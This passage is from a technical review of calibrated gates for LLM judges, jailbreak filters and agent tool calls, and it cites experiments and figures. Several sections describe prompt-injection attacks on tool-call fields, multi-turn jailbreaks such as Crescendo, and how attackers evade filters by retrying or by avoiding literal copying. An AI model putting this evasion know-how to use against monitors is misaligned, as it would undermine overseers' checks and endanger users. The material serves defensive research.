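A gate accepts more verdicts if its confidence score ranks them better. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that GPT-4's agreement with people didn't always rise with its confidence, even with simulated annotators. They therefore trained a small neural network on the judge's probabilities under many sets of example decisions. The training penalises the network unless it scores verdicts people agreed with at least a certain margin higher than verdicts they rejected. A theorem bounds how often the network will misrank a new pair, but the guarantee of agreement still comes from the threshold test in *Trust or Escalate*.

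With a cascade of three open models and an 85% target, the new score raised success on every dataset. The aim was 90% of runs:

| Dataset | Simulated annotators | Learned score | Acceptance with learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 36.9% |

Such failures are more likely to come from the data or the implementation than from the cause Jin and colleagues give, which is confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. Testing thresholds in a fixed order is valid however badly the scores rank the cases, so bad ranking should lower the acceptance rate, not the success rate. Bad ranking certainly can't explain the results for the judges' plain token probabilities, which missed the target on HH-RLHF in all 1,000 runs while the cascade accepted 58.6% of cases.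 The shortfall therefore isn't evidence against the theorem, but it shows that a team should check a calibrated judge on fresh labels before trusting it.

### Judging in both orders

*SCOPE* accounts for position bias in its confidence score by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. If the judge prefers answer A with 90% probability when A comes first but only 50% when A comes second, the average is 70% and the verdict counts as doubtful. This takes two calls instead of five, and it ranked verdicts better than simulated annotators in all six comparisons. The method requires the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services hide.

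*SCOPE* also replaces the high-probability guarantee with an average one. It chooses the most lenient threshold at which the number of wrong accepted verdicts, plus one, is at most α times the number accepted. With 280 accepted and α = 0.10, that allows 27 wrong verdicts instead of 21. Over 1,000 splits, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset. Because these averages are so close to the limit, a team that calibrates once probably has little better than an even chance of staying under it.

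This guarantee can't hold for a useless score, although the paper states it for any judge and any score. Suppose 20% of verdicts are wrong and the uncertainty scores are random. In about 11% of calibration sets (0.8¹⁰), the ten verdicts with the lowest uncertainty are all right, which is enough for the rule to accept some new verdicts, and 20% of those will be wrong. Cases where the rule accepts nothing don't lower the error rate among accepted verdicts, so that rate averages 20%, above the 10% limit. The limit held in the experiments, where the scores did carry information.

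At that 10% limit, *SCOPE* accepted 24.6% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 54.3% of the largest judge's on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. It accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a tuned threshold without a margin, but that threshold used ordinary token probabilities. The gain must come from *SCOPE*'s better score, because its rule is stricter than the tuned threshold when both use the same score.

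### Searching before abstaining

A judge may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the judge search the web before abstaining. The judge first assesses an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it reads the top three search results and assesses the answer again. It abstains only if its uncertainty is then above a second threshold. A verdict counts as correct if it is right about whether the answer is true, not if it matches people's preferences.

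Judges accepted far more cases when they could search. At a 20% error limit on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, an 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 7% of cases from memory alone and 82% with search. At a 5% limit, nearly all of the judges accepted almost nothing on the harder questions. Searching also made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases, which is why the second threshold is necessary.

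The proof gives a high-probability guarantee for one pair of thresholds chosen in advance. In the main experiments, Badshah and colleagues instead searched all pairs for the one that accepted the most cases, which requires a correction. They also report a version that makes this correction by dividing δ by the number of pairs. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, but at a 20% limit and δ = 0.05, the correction only raises the number of error-free verdicts needed from 14 to 76. In their main results, average error rates are at or below the limit for every judge and dataset, which is weaker evidence for the guarantee than a count of how many splits exceeded the limit.

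Because search results change, the searches were repeated about three months later on two of the datasets. Fewer than half of the top-three pages were the same, but the original thresholds still kept the average error rate under the limit.

### Choosing among many answers

When a judge chooses among ten candidate answers instead of two, it has to spread its probability over all of them, and its confidence in the best one becomes harder to interpret. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, split the choice into two steps. For each calibration question, they record the judge's rank for the answer people liked best. If the rank rule of conformal prediction, applied to these ranks, gives 3, the method shortlists the judge's top three answers to every new question. It then picks the top answer if that answer's margin over the second is large enough,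 and otherwise abstains.

If the shortlist contains people's favourite at least 90% of the time, and the second step is right at least 90% of the time in those cases, the final choice agrees with people at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This calculation assumes that the shortlist misses the favourite no more often among the accepted questions than among all questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues support this assumption with data but can't prove it.

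With ten candidates and the largest judge, the two-step method accepted 64–72% of questions and met the 81% agreement target in 95–97% of runs. The one-step method with the same score accepted 50–58% of questions and met the target in 72–79% of runs, but these last rates are inconsistent with the other results. On HH-RLHF, the one-step method's agreement averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs. The target is almost four standard deviations below that average, so at least 90% of runs must have met it, whatever the shape of the distribution, yet the reported figure is 79.3%. The results therefore don't establish that the two-step method is more reliable, though its higher acceptance rate may be real.

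Conformal prediction can replace a judge's single rubric score with a range of scores. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested this on scores for summaries, and the ranges contained the human score as often as guaranteed for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion. Their width depended more on the criterion than on the judge. The refund shop could send a reply whose range is 4 to 5 and pass one whose range is 3 to 5 to an employee. As with the invoice dates, the theorem would limit the error rate among all replies, not among those sent.

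### What agreement with people leaves out

*Trust or Escalate* counts a judge model's verdict as correct when it matches the majority of annotators, even if they prefer an answer with factual errors. One example asks who Nikola Tesla was. The first answer is "A great electrical engineer", and the second is much longer but calls Tesla "she" throughout. Mistral-7B and all the annotators preferred the second, so the verdict counts as correct. That may be fair if the question is which answer people like. But a shop that wants replies to match its returns policy needs labels from people who have checked the policy. The same theorem will then limit how often the judge disagrees with those labels, which is a more useful error to limit.

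*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* targets correctness directly, but its main labels came from another LLM that compared each answer with a reference, so its error limit applies to errors as labeled by that LLM.

The cases that the guarantee covers also tend to be easier. Jung and colleagues collected three to five annotators' opinions on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority in the cases that the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% in those it withheld. Sending contested cases to people is sensible, but a team that compares two models using only the accepted verdicts leaves out many of the close calls, so the result may not hold for all cases. At a 90% target, the judge also agrees with the majority on accepted cases only about as often as a randomly chosen annotator does.

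Groups of cases can fail inside a good average here too. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates a judge by group, and warns that this may not protect groups missing from the calibration data and that it inherits the limitations of the human labels. (Averages over many cases are easier to repair, because a team can correct them with the judge's measured error rates, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does.)

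A threshold is calibrated for one judge, one prompt and one kind of case. The cascade in *Trust or Escalate* still met its guarantee when Jung and colleagues calibrated it on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, but they kept the same judges and prompts. A new judge may rank cases just as well but score them on a different scale, so that a threshold of 0.8 would give a different error rate.

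Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied a related problem by transferring score corrections between eight tasks, in 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and tasks. Corrections fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for corrections fitted on just 16 labelled cases from the new task. They also prove that unlabelled cases alone can't guarantee a repair, because they don't show which verdicts are right.

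Sixteen labels can improve a score but are too few to certify a 10% error limit at δ = 0.10. That usually takes hundreds of labelled cases. If the shop changes its judge every two months and labels 500 cases each time, it needs 3,000 human verdicts a year. With about 100 labels, Li, Miao and colleagues kept the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy to about 5%, and to under 1% when each workload had its own threshold. They measured that loss relative to GPT-6, so it doesn't include GPT-6's own errors.

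## Experiments on safety filters and tool calls

The guarantees for judge models limit how often a judge disagrees with people, whichever way it errs. With a safety filter, the two kinds of error hurt different people, since a false refusal affects an honest customer and a miss affects whoever the harmful output reaches. Most of the experiments below limit one of these errors and then measure how much the limit increases the other.

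### Limiting false refusals

Bista and colleagues built the phishing filter ConformalGuard to limit false refusals. They collected 39,935 public emails and set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration. The filter gives each new email a conformal p-value, which is low if few of the 2,000 have a suspicion score at least as high. A p-value of 0.01 or less means that at most 19 of them do. The p-value determines the action:

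| p-value | Action | Limit on legitimate emails that get this action or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.10 | clear automatically | none |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | send to an analyst | 10% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | escalate to a specialist | 1% |
| 0.005 or less | block reversibly | 0.5% |

The test compared three scorers at a 1% target. One was BERT, a small older language model that Bista and colleagues trained on 26,202 of the emails. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, were only prompted for the probability of phishing. Each cell gives the false refusal rate, then recall.

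| Scorer | Distinct scores | Threshold tuned on validation data | Conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%; 99.6% | 0.6%; 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%; 93.8% | 0.8%; 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%; 88.7% | 0.1%; 56.4% |

Claude's false refusals fell by four fifths, but its miss rate doubled from 6.2% to 12.5%. With GPT-4o, the gate missed 44% of the malicious emails. Bista and colleagues say they would reject that scorer for this use.

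They also estimate that if 2% of emails are malicious, the BERT filter with the conformal threshold would wrongly flag 58 legitimate emails per 10,000 emails received, compared with 83 for the tuned threshold. But these figures count only emails with p-values up to 0.01, and the tiers send every email with a p-value up to 0.10 to an analyst. At that cut-off, BERT flagged 9.7% of legitimate emails, or about 950 per 10,000 emails received. A security team that adopts the tiers as published should plan for the larger number.

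The recall figures may not carry over to a real inbox either. About 71% of the "malicious" emails were ordinary spam. A simple text classifier also identified which archive an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so a scorer may have partly learned to recognize archives.

### Why coarse scores are hard to calibrate

Claude gave every email one of eleven scores, five of them at or below 0.3 and six at or above 0.7. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident scores, converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts back. If the constant is 2, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.8 becomes 0.67. The emails stay in the same order, and those that shared a score still share one. A threshold set on the rescaled validation scores therefore falls between the same two groups of emails as before, and the gate makes the same decisions. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising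 step function to the scores, also changed nothing for Claude and GPT-4o.

Bista and colleagues blame the coarse scores for this, but temperature scaling made no difference to BERT's results either. A correction that preserves the order of the scores can't change the decisions of a gate whose threshold comes from the same validation data. Coarse scores matter because they leave few places to put a threshold. Claude's conformal gate had a recall of 87.5% at both the 1% and the 5% target, because no usable threshold lay in between. Recall fell to 72.9% at a 0.5% target and to 4.0% at 0.1%.

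Ties probably also explain why Claude's tuned threshold overshot by so much. The 1% point likely fell inside a block of emails with equal scores, and the tuned rule flagged the whole block, whereas the conformal rule leaves out a block that would break the limit. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because a gate that wrongly flags 4% of legitimate emails would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, and a 1% target allows only 17. If ties are the cause, most of Claude's improvement came from handling them correctly, which a careful programmer could do without the theorem.

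Averaging several runs gives finer scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and compared the score from a single run with the mean score from three. Averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with a false refusal rate of about 0.5% in both cases. Finer scores can't fully explain the gain in recall, because the single random run had more distinct scores than the original GPT-4o scorer (33 against 10) but only half its recall. Averaging presumably also cancels some of the random error in each run. It triples the number of model calls, and a team using it has to settle the averaging procedure before calibrating.

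Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall further, to 80.0%, with a false refusal rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number.

### Limiting missed attacks

Zhang and colleagues built Conf-Guard to filter attacks that span several turns. It limits the rate of missed attacks by using a threshold calibrated only on malicious conversations.

After each turn, the filter scores the LLM's new reply before the user sees it. One part is an existing classifier's estimate of the probability of a jailbreak. The other measures how unusual the reply is, using its average distance from the five most similar replies in a collection of harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues either add the two parts or give each its own gate. If either gate can halt the conversation, no correction is necessary, because one gate alone already meets the limit on missed attacks. If both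 gates must trigger to halt it, each may miss only half as many attacks as the limit allows.

With 416 malicious calibration conversations and a 90% target, the threshold must stop at least 376 of them in time (0.9 × 417, rounded up). A new attack of the same kind then has at most a 10% chance of succeeding.

The limit held in all 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and timing, as the theorem predicts when calibration and test conversations come from the same source. The number of harmless conversations the filter halts is therefore more informative. Zhang and colleagues compared Conf-Guard with seven existing classifiers, five of which can score replies. The table shows the best of those five for each dataset when every filter wrongly halts 5% of harmless conversations. "Compliant" means that the target model was prompted to put compliance ahead of safety.

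| Attacker | Target model | Attacks missed by the best classifier | Attacks missed by Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | Gemini 2.5 Flash, compliant | 50 of 89 (Qwen3Guard) | 42 of 89 |
| people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 of 86 (Qwen3Guard) | 17 of 86 |
| LLM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, compliant | 27 of 208 (WildGuard) | 26 of 208 |
| LLM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 of 208 (HarmBench) | 21 of 208 |
| LLM | GPT-5, compliant | 8 of 208 (WildGuard) | 7 of 208 |
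| LLM | GPT-5 | 12 of 208 (WildGuard) | 8 of 208 |

Another of the seven reads only users' messages. When all the filters had to decide from the user's message, before the LLM replied, Conf-Guard missed fewer attacks than every classifier with an adjustable threshold. The last classifier, GPT-4.1, returns only yes or no, so Zhang and colleagues set Conf-Guard to roughly GPT-4.1's false refusal rate to compare the two. Conf-Guard missed fewer attacks in 11 of 12 comparisons.

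On the attacks run by an LLM, Conf-Guard led the best classifier by at most four conversations in 208. But a team wouldn't know in advance which classifier is best. HarmBench's classifier missed 9.6% of attacks on one dataset and 87.6% on another. Conf-Guard did about as well as the best classifier each time, though Zhang and colleagues needed another set of malicious conversations to choose which version to use.

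The attacks written by people show how much a strong guarantee would cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the compliant model, no version of Conf-Guard could have a target above 55% without halting more than 5% of harmless conversations. A 55% target still allows 45% of attacks to succeed. Against the LLM attacker, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the compliant model, the target could go as high as 85.5%. (There were only 89 harmless test conversations in the first case, so the 5% is about four conversations.)

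These false refusal rates are measured per conversation. A filter that seems accurate on single messages can still interrupt many long conversations, because it can make a mistake at every turn. For example, if it wrongly halted 0.5% of harmless turns independently, it would halt 4.9% of harmless ten-turn conversations.

### Separate limits for the fields of a tool call

An LLM agent that pays invoices fills in a tool call with an account, an amount and a message. Someone who controls a document the agent reads may try to change one of these fields. Outside text can reasonably influence the message, but it should never choose the account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) therefore sets separate limits for fields with different roles, including recipients (people or accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary text. In the paper, a field is violated if untrusted text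 changed its value against the user's intent.

A single limit over all fields can allow a high violation rate in a rare type of field. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 fields, 120 (12%) of which are recipients. A 1% limit over all fields allows ten violations. If all ten are in recipient fields, 10/120 or about 8% of recipients are wrong. In general, a limit α over all fields guarantees only a limit of α/p for a type that makes up a share p of them. To guarantee 1% for recipients, the single limit would have to be 0.12%, and the gate would then be just as strict about the wording of messages.

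Dilution can be much worse than this. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, a gate with a 10% limit on violations across all fields allowed violations in only 2.9% of fields, but it let through every attacked recipient field.

The remedy is to run conformal risk control separately for each role. The score for a field is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request, so a high score suggests that the value came from that text. If the score is above the role's threshold, the gate restores a trusted value if one exists, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

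Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six models on another benchmark, AgentDojo. At a 1% limit, 0.0–0.3% of recipient fields were violated and allowed. Reweighting the fields under a single threshold worked less well, because each version they tried either exceeded the limit or blocked so much that some models completed hardly any tasks.

However, the separate limits reduced the share of tasks completed. The table gives the average share when the gate rejects a suspicious call and when it restores the trusted value.

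| Defence | Tasks completed if calls are rejected | Tasks completed if values are restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One calibrated limit for all fields | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Calibrated limit for each role | 9.9% | 25.2% |

These are estimates from recordings, in which the agent can't respond to a rejection by trying something else. The tradeoff is also steep partly because between 85% and 94% of the benchmark's recipient fields were under attack, so a 1% limit meant stopping almost every attack.

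Few fields are under attack in ordinary use, so a gate that stops nothing could meet the same limit. Rahman and colleagues point out that calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this because it limits the miss rate.

A separate 1% limit for credentials needs at least 99 calibration fields containing credentials, but the calibration sets had between 0 and 22. The lowest limit they could support averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with recipients and commands and certified the pool at 1%. Pooling reintroduces dilution, because if 15 of the 500 fields in the pool are credentials, a 1% limit on the pool allows violations in a third of the credentials. No credential violations occurred in the tests, but even the roughly 91 credential fields from all six models together support a limit of only about 3% at δ = 0.05.

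The sample sizes may also overstate the evidence. One run can produce several recipient fields that tend to resemble each other, but the high-probability guarantee assumes they are independent. Sampling one field per role from each run would fix this but would shrink the calibration set. None of these limits cover the choice of tool, the order of calls, or private information that leaks through the text of a message.

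### Filters that act during generation

A filter can also intervene while the LLM is still writing. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits how often such a filter changes answers that would have been safe without it. Before the filter accepts a token, a small classifier estimates V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. If the token brings V below a threshold c, the filter rejects it and draws a new one.

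If V were exact, the threshold alone would limit unnecessary changes. Suppose 90% of the LLM's answers to every prompt are safe, so the odds against a safe answer start at 1 to 9. With c = 0.3, the filter intervenes only if these odds rise above 7 to 3, 21 times higher. Among answers that end up safe, the odds don't rise on average. By the same argument as for the betting test, the chance that they ever grow 21-fold is therefore at most 1/21, or 4.8%.

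The classifier only estimates V, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate c on safe answers with conformal risk control. The measured rate of unnecessary changes closely followed the target. On three datasets, the share of harmless answers rose from 76–86% to 92.5–93.5%, but with targets that allow the filter to alter 45%, 65% and 85% of safe answers. The guarantee is weak at these settings. Still, altering a safe answer is less of a loss than refusing, because the altered answer may still be useful. The same small Llama model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final answers.

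*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks the text after each complete statement. If a guard model flags the newest statement, the filter deletes it and the LLM writes another. After too many attempts, the filter randomly changes the LLM's stored internal state to get more varied text.

Kang and colleagues prove a high-probability limit on average risk, where the risk of an answer is one minus the guard's probability that it is safe. For example, if the average risk on 500 calibration answers is 3%, the limit at δ = 0.05 is just over 5%. They tested the method on prompts designed to break two Llama models' safety training. Every certified setting kept the average risk below a 10% limit. The filter also had a lower average risk than writing ten answers and keeping the safest, and it took about 7 seconds per prompt, compared with more than 40. Storing the guard's intermediate results reduced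 the filter's time to under 5 seconds. Because all the prompts were attacks, the tests don't show how often the filter alters harmless answers.

Another of their theorems states that deleting single statements gives the same distribution of answers as discarding whole unsafe answers and starting again. This is false in general, and the proof contains an error in the probability of the retries. Suppose the LLM begins half of its answers with sentence A and half with sentence B, both harmless. After A, 10% of continuations are safe, and after B, 90% are. If the filter discards whole unsafe answers, 10% of the final answers begin with A. If it deletes only the unsafe continuation and retries from the first sentence, half of the final answers begin with A. Masking distorts the output of constrained decoding in the same way.

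The difference matters when the guard makes mistakes. If the guard misses 10% of unsafe continuations and never flags a safe one, about 9% of the final answers are unsafe when the filter discards whole answers, but 24% when it deletes single statements. The rate is higher because each new attempt after A is another chance for the guard to miss an unsafe continuation. The certified limit doesn't reflect this, because it counts an unsafe answer as low-risk if the guard rates it safe. The filter by Einbinder and colleagues can avoid the problem with any threshold above 0.1, because V is only 0.1 after sentence A and the filter then rejects A at once.

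### Sending, regenerating or escalating

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Conformal Actuator, a single gate that decides whether to send an answer or to abstain, regenerate or escalate. Once in use, the gate needs one score for each answer and no labels. During calibration, each answer also has a severity between 0 and 1, which measures how far it is from the truth and is the loss if the gate sends the answer.

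Pang and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α. This limits the overall error rate, weighted by severity, not the delivered error rate.

Their version of conformal risk control groups the calibration examples into batches and either resamples each batch or takes a randomly weighted average of its losses. Random weighting gave the most stable thresholds in their tests. The drawback is that the correction for sample size depends on the number of batches rather than the number of examples. With 500 examples in 50 batches, the lowest possible limit is 1/51, or about 2%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary conformal risk control.

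The experiments used four question-answering datasets and two scores: an LLM judge's grade and a measure of how closely an answer agreed with other answers to the same question. The table shows how much lower average severity was among sent answers than withheld ones.

| Gate | α = 1% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's grade, fixed cut-offs from 0.99 to 0.80 | 12.8% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
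| Judge's grade, calibrated | 98.9% | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| Agreement between answers, calibrated | 97.9% | 93.6% | 86.0% |

Pang and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to calibration. But both gates use the same grade, so calibration can only have moved the threshold. A gate that withheld only gibberish would also do well on this measure, because the withheld answers would be so bad. Some candidate answers contained deliberate noise, which probably made them easy to spot. A shop choosing between these gates would need to know what share of answers each sends and how severe the errors in those answers are.

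The guarantee also covers only one pass through the gate. If the shop allows up to three attempts at each reply, a 5% limit per attempt guarantees only a 15% limit overall, unless the shop calibrates on the final result of the whole loop.

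## Tests under changed data and attack

In most of those experiments, the calibration and test cases came from the same source. Whenever a shop changes a prompt or starts selling something new, its new cases no longer match the ones used for calibration, and attackers try to cause such a mismatch on purpose.

### Where the proofs use exchangeability

The rank argument relies on exchangeability to claim that a new good reply's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose the refund shop has calibrated its threshold at 0.30 and then switches to an LLM that words its replies more cautiously, which raises every doubt score by 0.05. With the threshold unchanged, a good reply now passes only if it would have scored 0.25 or less before. If 75% of good replies scored that low, the gate now rejects 25% of good replies instead of 10%.

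Conformal risk control relies on the assumption when it treats the new loss as one more draw from the calibration losses, and *Learn then Test* relies on it when it treats accepted calibration outputs as a sample of future accepted outputs. The assumption fails if the shop starts selling coffee machines with a fourteen-day return period and the LLM keeps promising thirty days, or if customers learn which phrases get a refund approved.

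An attacker who can retry can get past a gate even when its error guarantee holds. If the gate misses 10% of attacks, as the guarantee allows, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

Some error limits hold under attack because they don't depend on what attackers send. The phishing filter ConformalGuard calibrates its limit on false refusals using only legitimate emails, so a new style of phishing can lower its recall without affecting that limit. According to Bista and colleagues, the main threats to the limit are changes in legitimate email and attackers who get their own messages into the calibration set.

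### How far a limit can move

The *total variation distance* ε between two sources of data is the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under the two sources. A gate's mistake is an event, so if its probability is at most α on the calibration source, it is at most α + ε on the live source. For example, if α is 1% and ε is 3%, the live error rate is at most 4%.

The error rate can come close to this worst case. Suppose 97% of live requests resemble the calibration set and 3% concern coffee machines. If the gate accepts a wrong reply to every coffee machine request, the overall error rate is 0.97 × 1% + 3%, or 3.97%.

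The delivered error rate can rise much further. Suppose the gate again accepts all the wrong coffee machine replies, along with 30% of the ordinary replies, and 1% of those accepted ordinary replies are bad. It then accepts 32.1% of all replies, and about 10% of those are bad. For this rate, ε has to be the distance between the *accepted* outputs of the two sources.

In practice nobody knows ε, and for raw text it is usually very large. If a classifier can tell two equally common sources apart with accuracy A, ε is at least 2A − 1. A simple classifier recognised Bista and colleagues' email archives with 97.7% accuracy, which would make ε at least 0.954 and raise a 1% limit to at least 96.4% under the bound. For false refusals, only the distance between the two sets of scores matters, and it can be far smaller. Rahman and colleagues gradually added noise to the detector that scores their tool-call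 fields, and one set of fixed thresholds exceeded its 2% limit only when ε reached about 0.41. The bound would have allowed a rate above 40% at that point, so it is too loose for planning around large changes, though it is useful for very small ones.

### New email sources, planted claims and unseen attacks

Bista and colleagues calibrated their filter to wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate emails, then tested it on emails from a different archive. After calibration on the Enron archive, the filter with the BERT scorer wrongly flagged 2.1% of 801 legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin archive. That is about 17 emails, compared with 8 at the target rate. A filter with a true rate of 1% would have less than a 1% chance of flagging that many. When the calibration and test emails both came from SpamAssassin, the rate was 1.1%.

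The direction of the change mattered for GPT-4o. When calibrated on SpamAssassin, it flagged 1.7% of Enron emails, compared with 0.1% when calibrated on Enron itself. When calibrated on Enron, it flagged no SpamAssassin emails. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so the two calibrations probably picked neighbouring cut-offs, one of which also flags all the Enron emails that share the next score. Claude flagged less than 1% of emails in both directions.

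Claim filters, which delete doubtful statements from an answer, did worse. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-4B to write and score test answers, and calibrated the filter on two alternative sets of 50 examples. One set came from Qwen3-4B itself and the other from the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. With the GPT-4 set, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially at strict targets, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. Some entailment models appeared to withstand the change, but they kept few true claims, and the pattern changed when Llama 3.2 or SmolLM2 wrote the answers. (People had labelled the GPT-4 claims and GPT-5 nano labelled the rest, so part of the gap may come from the change of labeller.)

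Chen and colleagues then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims, and each was kept only if the model classified it as something it might have produced itself. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply as the proportion of planted claims rose. This test is severe because a single remaining false claim stops an answer from counting as fully correct. If an answer has two planted claims and the filter independently catches each 90% of the time, 19% of such answers still contain at least one.

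Planting false claims in the calibration set too can restore the guarantee. When the test answers had a planting rate of 25%, the filter fell far below its target if calibrated at a 10% rate, but met it at 25% or 50%. The stricter threshold also left many more answers blank. A team that doesn't know how many false claims to expect can calibrate for a high rate, but its customers will then receive more blank replies.

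Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten multi-turn attack strategies and tested it on three others, including Crescendo, which moves step by step from harmless questions to harmful ones. The limit on missed attacks held for most of the underlying classifiers but failed for some, including Llama Prompt Guard 2, which reads only the user's messages. The same LLM played the attacker for all thirteen strategies, so the test did not cover a change of attacker.

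### Tool calls under transfer and adaptive attack

Rahman and colleagues' separate limits for recipients, credentials and other fields held up best, though calibration was only part of the reason. They calibrated thresholds on one source and applied them unchanged to eight conditions with new attacks or new models. The limit was 2% of recipient fields. The table gives averages over 20 random splits, and the last column shows the violation rate in the worst condition.

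| Thresholds | Conditions within the limit | Worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: one fixed for all fields | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| Frozen: one conformal for all fields | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| Frozen: fixed for each role | 100% | 0% |
| Frozen: conformal for each role | 100% | 0% |
| Recalibrated: fixed for each role | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| Recalibrated: conformal for each role | 97.5% | 0.8% |

With frozen thresholds, all of the difference in results came from splitting the fields by role, and none from the conformal correction. Recalibration lowered compliance, presumably because the frozen thresholds were stricter than a 2% limit requires. The drawback of the frozen thresholds was that the conformal version changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields.

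The correction did help when the tools were new. Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of the AgentDojo benchmark's four sets of tools and tested on the fourth, for each of six models. Separate conformal thresholds for each role met the 2% limit in all 24 cases, with a highest rate of 1.5%. Separate fixed thresholds for each role met it in 19 cases, and a single conformal threshold met it in 12.

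An attacker who knows about the detector can choose the injection it is least likely to notice. Rahman and colleagues simulated this by picking the least detectable of several successful injections from attack families absent from calibration. Violations reached 3.6–6.5% with a single fixed threshold but were 0.0% with a separate conformal threshold for each role. The simulated attacker only picked from a list, and the threat model excludes attackers who use the model's gradients to optimise a prompt against it.

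A different kind of attack came closer to defeating the detector. Its score relies on text overlap, so an attacker can avoid copying the malicious value word for word. With the attacker's literal text removed, one overlap score fell from an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A single threshold frozen before the change then allowed violations in 4.8% of recipient fields on average and 60% at worst. Recalibrated thresholds for each role brought the average down to 0.04%, but only by changing or blocking 84% of harmless fields. (The frozen and recalibrated gates also differ in how they divide the fields, so the comparison doesn't isolate recalibration.)

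### Moving a threshold to another dataset

The worst results come from Kotte, who calibrated thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another. Gates calibrated on names in news were tested on names in social media or Wikipedia, and gates calibrated on trivia were tested on Google search questions. A fixed threshold missed the target of a 10% delivered error rate in 14 of 16 transfers.

The models were wrong on 40–84% of the new cases, so by the formula for minimum abstention, even a perfect gate would have had to withhold 33–82% of them. Most gates for these tasks could not be certified at 10% on their own data either. The 14 failures therefore show that such thresholds should not be reused on new data, but not how much the shift contributed to the failures.

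### Reweighting and recalibration

Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose 10% of the shop's 1,000 calibration replies are in Welsh, but 40% of live replies are. Each Welsh case then gets a weight of 40/10 = 4, and each English case gets a weight of 60/90 = 2/3. The rank rule uses the sum of these weights instead of a count of cases, and the new case gets a weight too.

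Estimating the weights takes only unlabelled live messages. But the method assumes that Welsh replies are as error-prone as before, and it doesn't work for a language missing from the calibration set. Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases to (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which here is 1,000² ÷ 2,000 = 500. For free text, the relevant groups are rarely as obvious as two languages, so the weights are uncertain.

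In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the user fixes the weights in advance instead of estimating them, for example by giving recent cases more weight. The guarantee weakens as the heavily weighted cases differ more from the new one.

Recalibration handles any kind of change if the shop can label enough new cases before the data change again. Bista and colleagues tested how many legitimate emails their filter needs for this. With BERT and a 1% target, the false refusal rate averaged 0.6% at every calibration size from 100 to 2,000 emails. With 100 emails, however, the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points, so many single calibrations would exceed the target. The standard deviation fell to 0.2 points with 1,000 emails. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails, with full human review until a new system has collected that many.

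Each recalibration also risks drawing an unlucky sample. If the shop recalibrates monthly with δ = 0.05 and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one bad threshold in a year is 46%. Keeping that yearly chance to 5% requires a monthly δ of about 0.004.

### Adjusting the threshold after every error

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that needs no assumption about the data in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It changes the working error level after each case:

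αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

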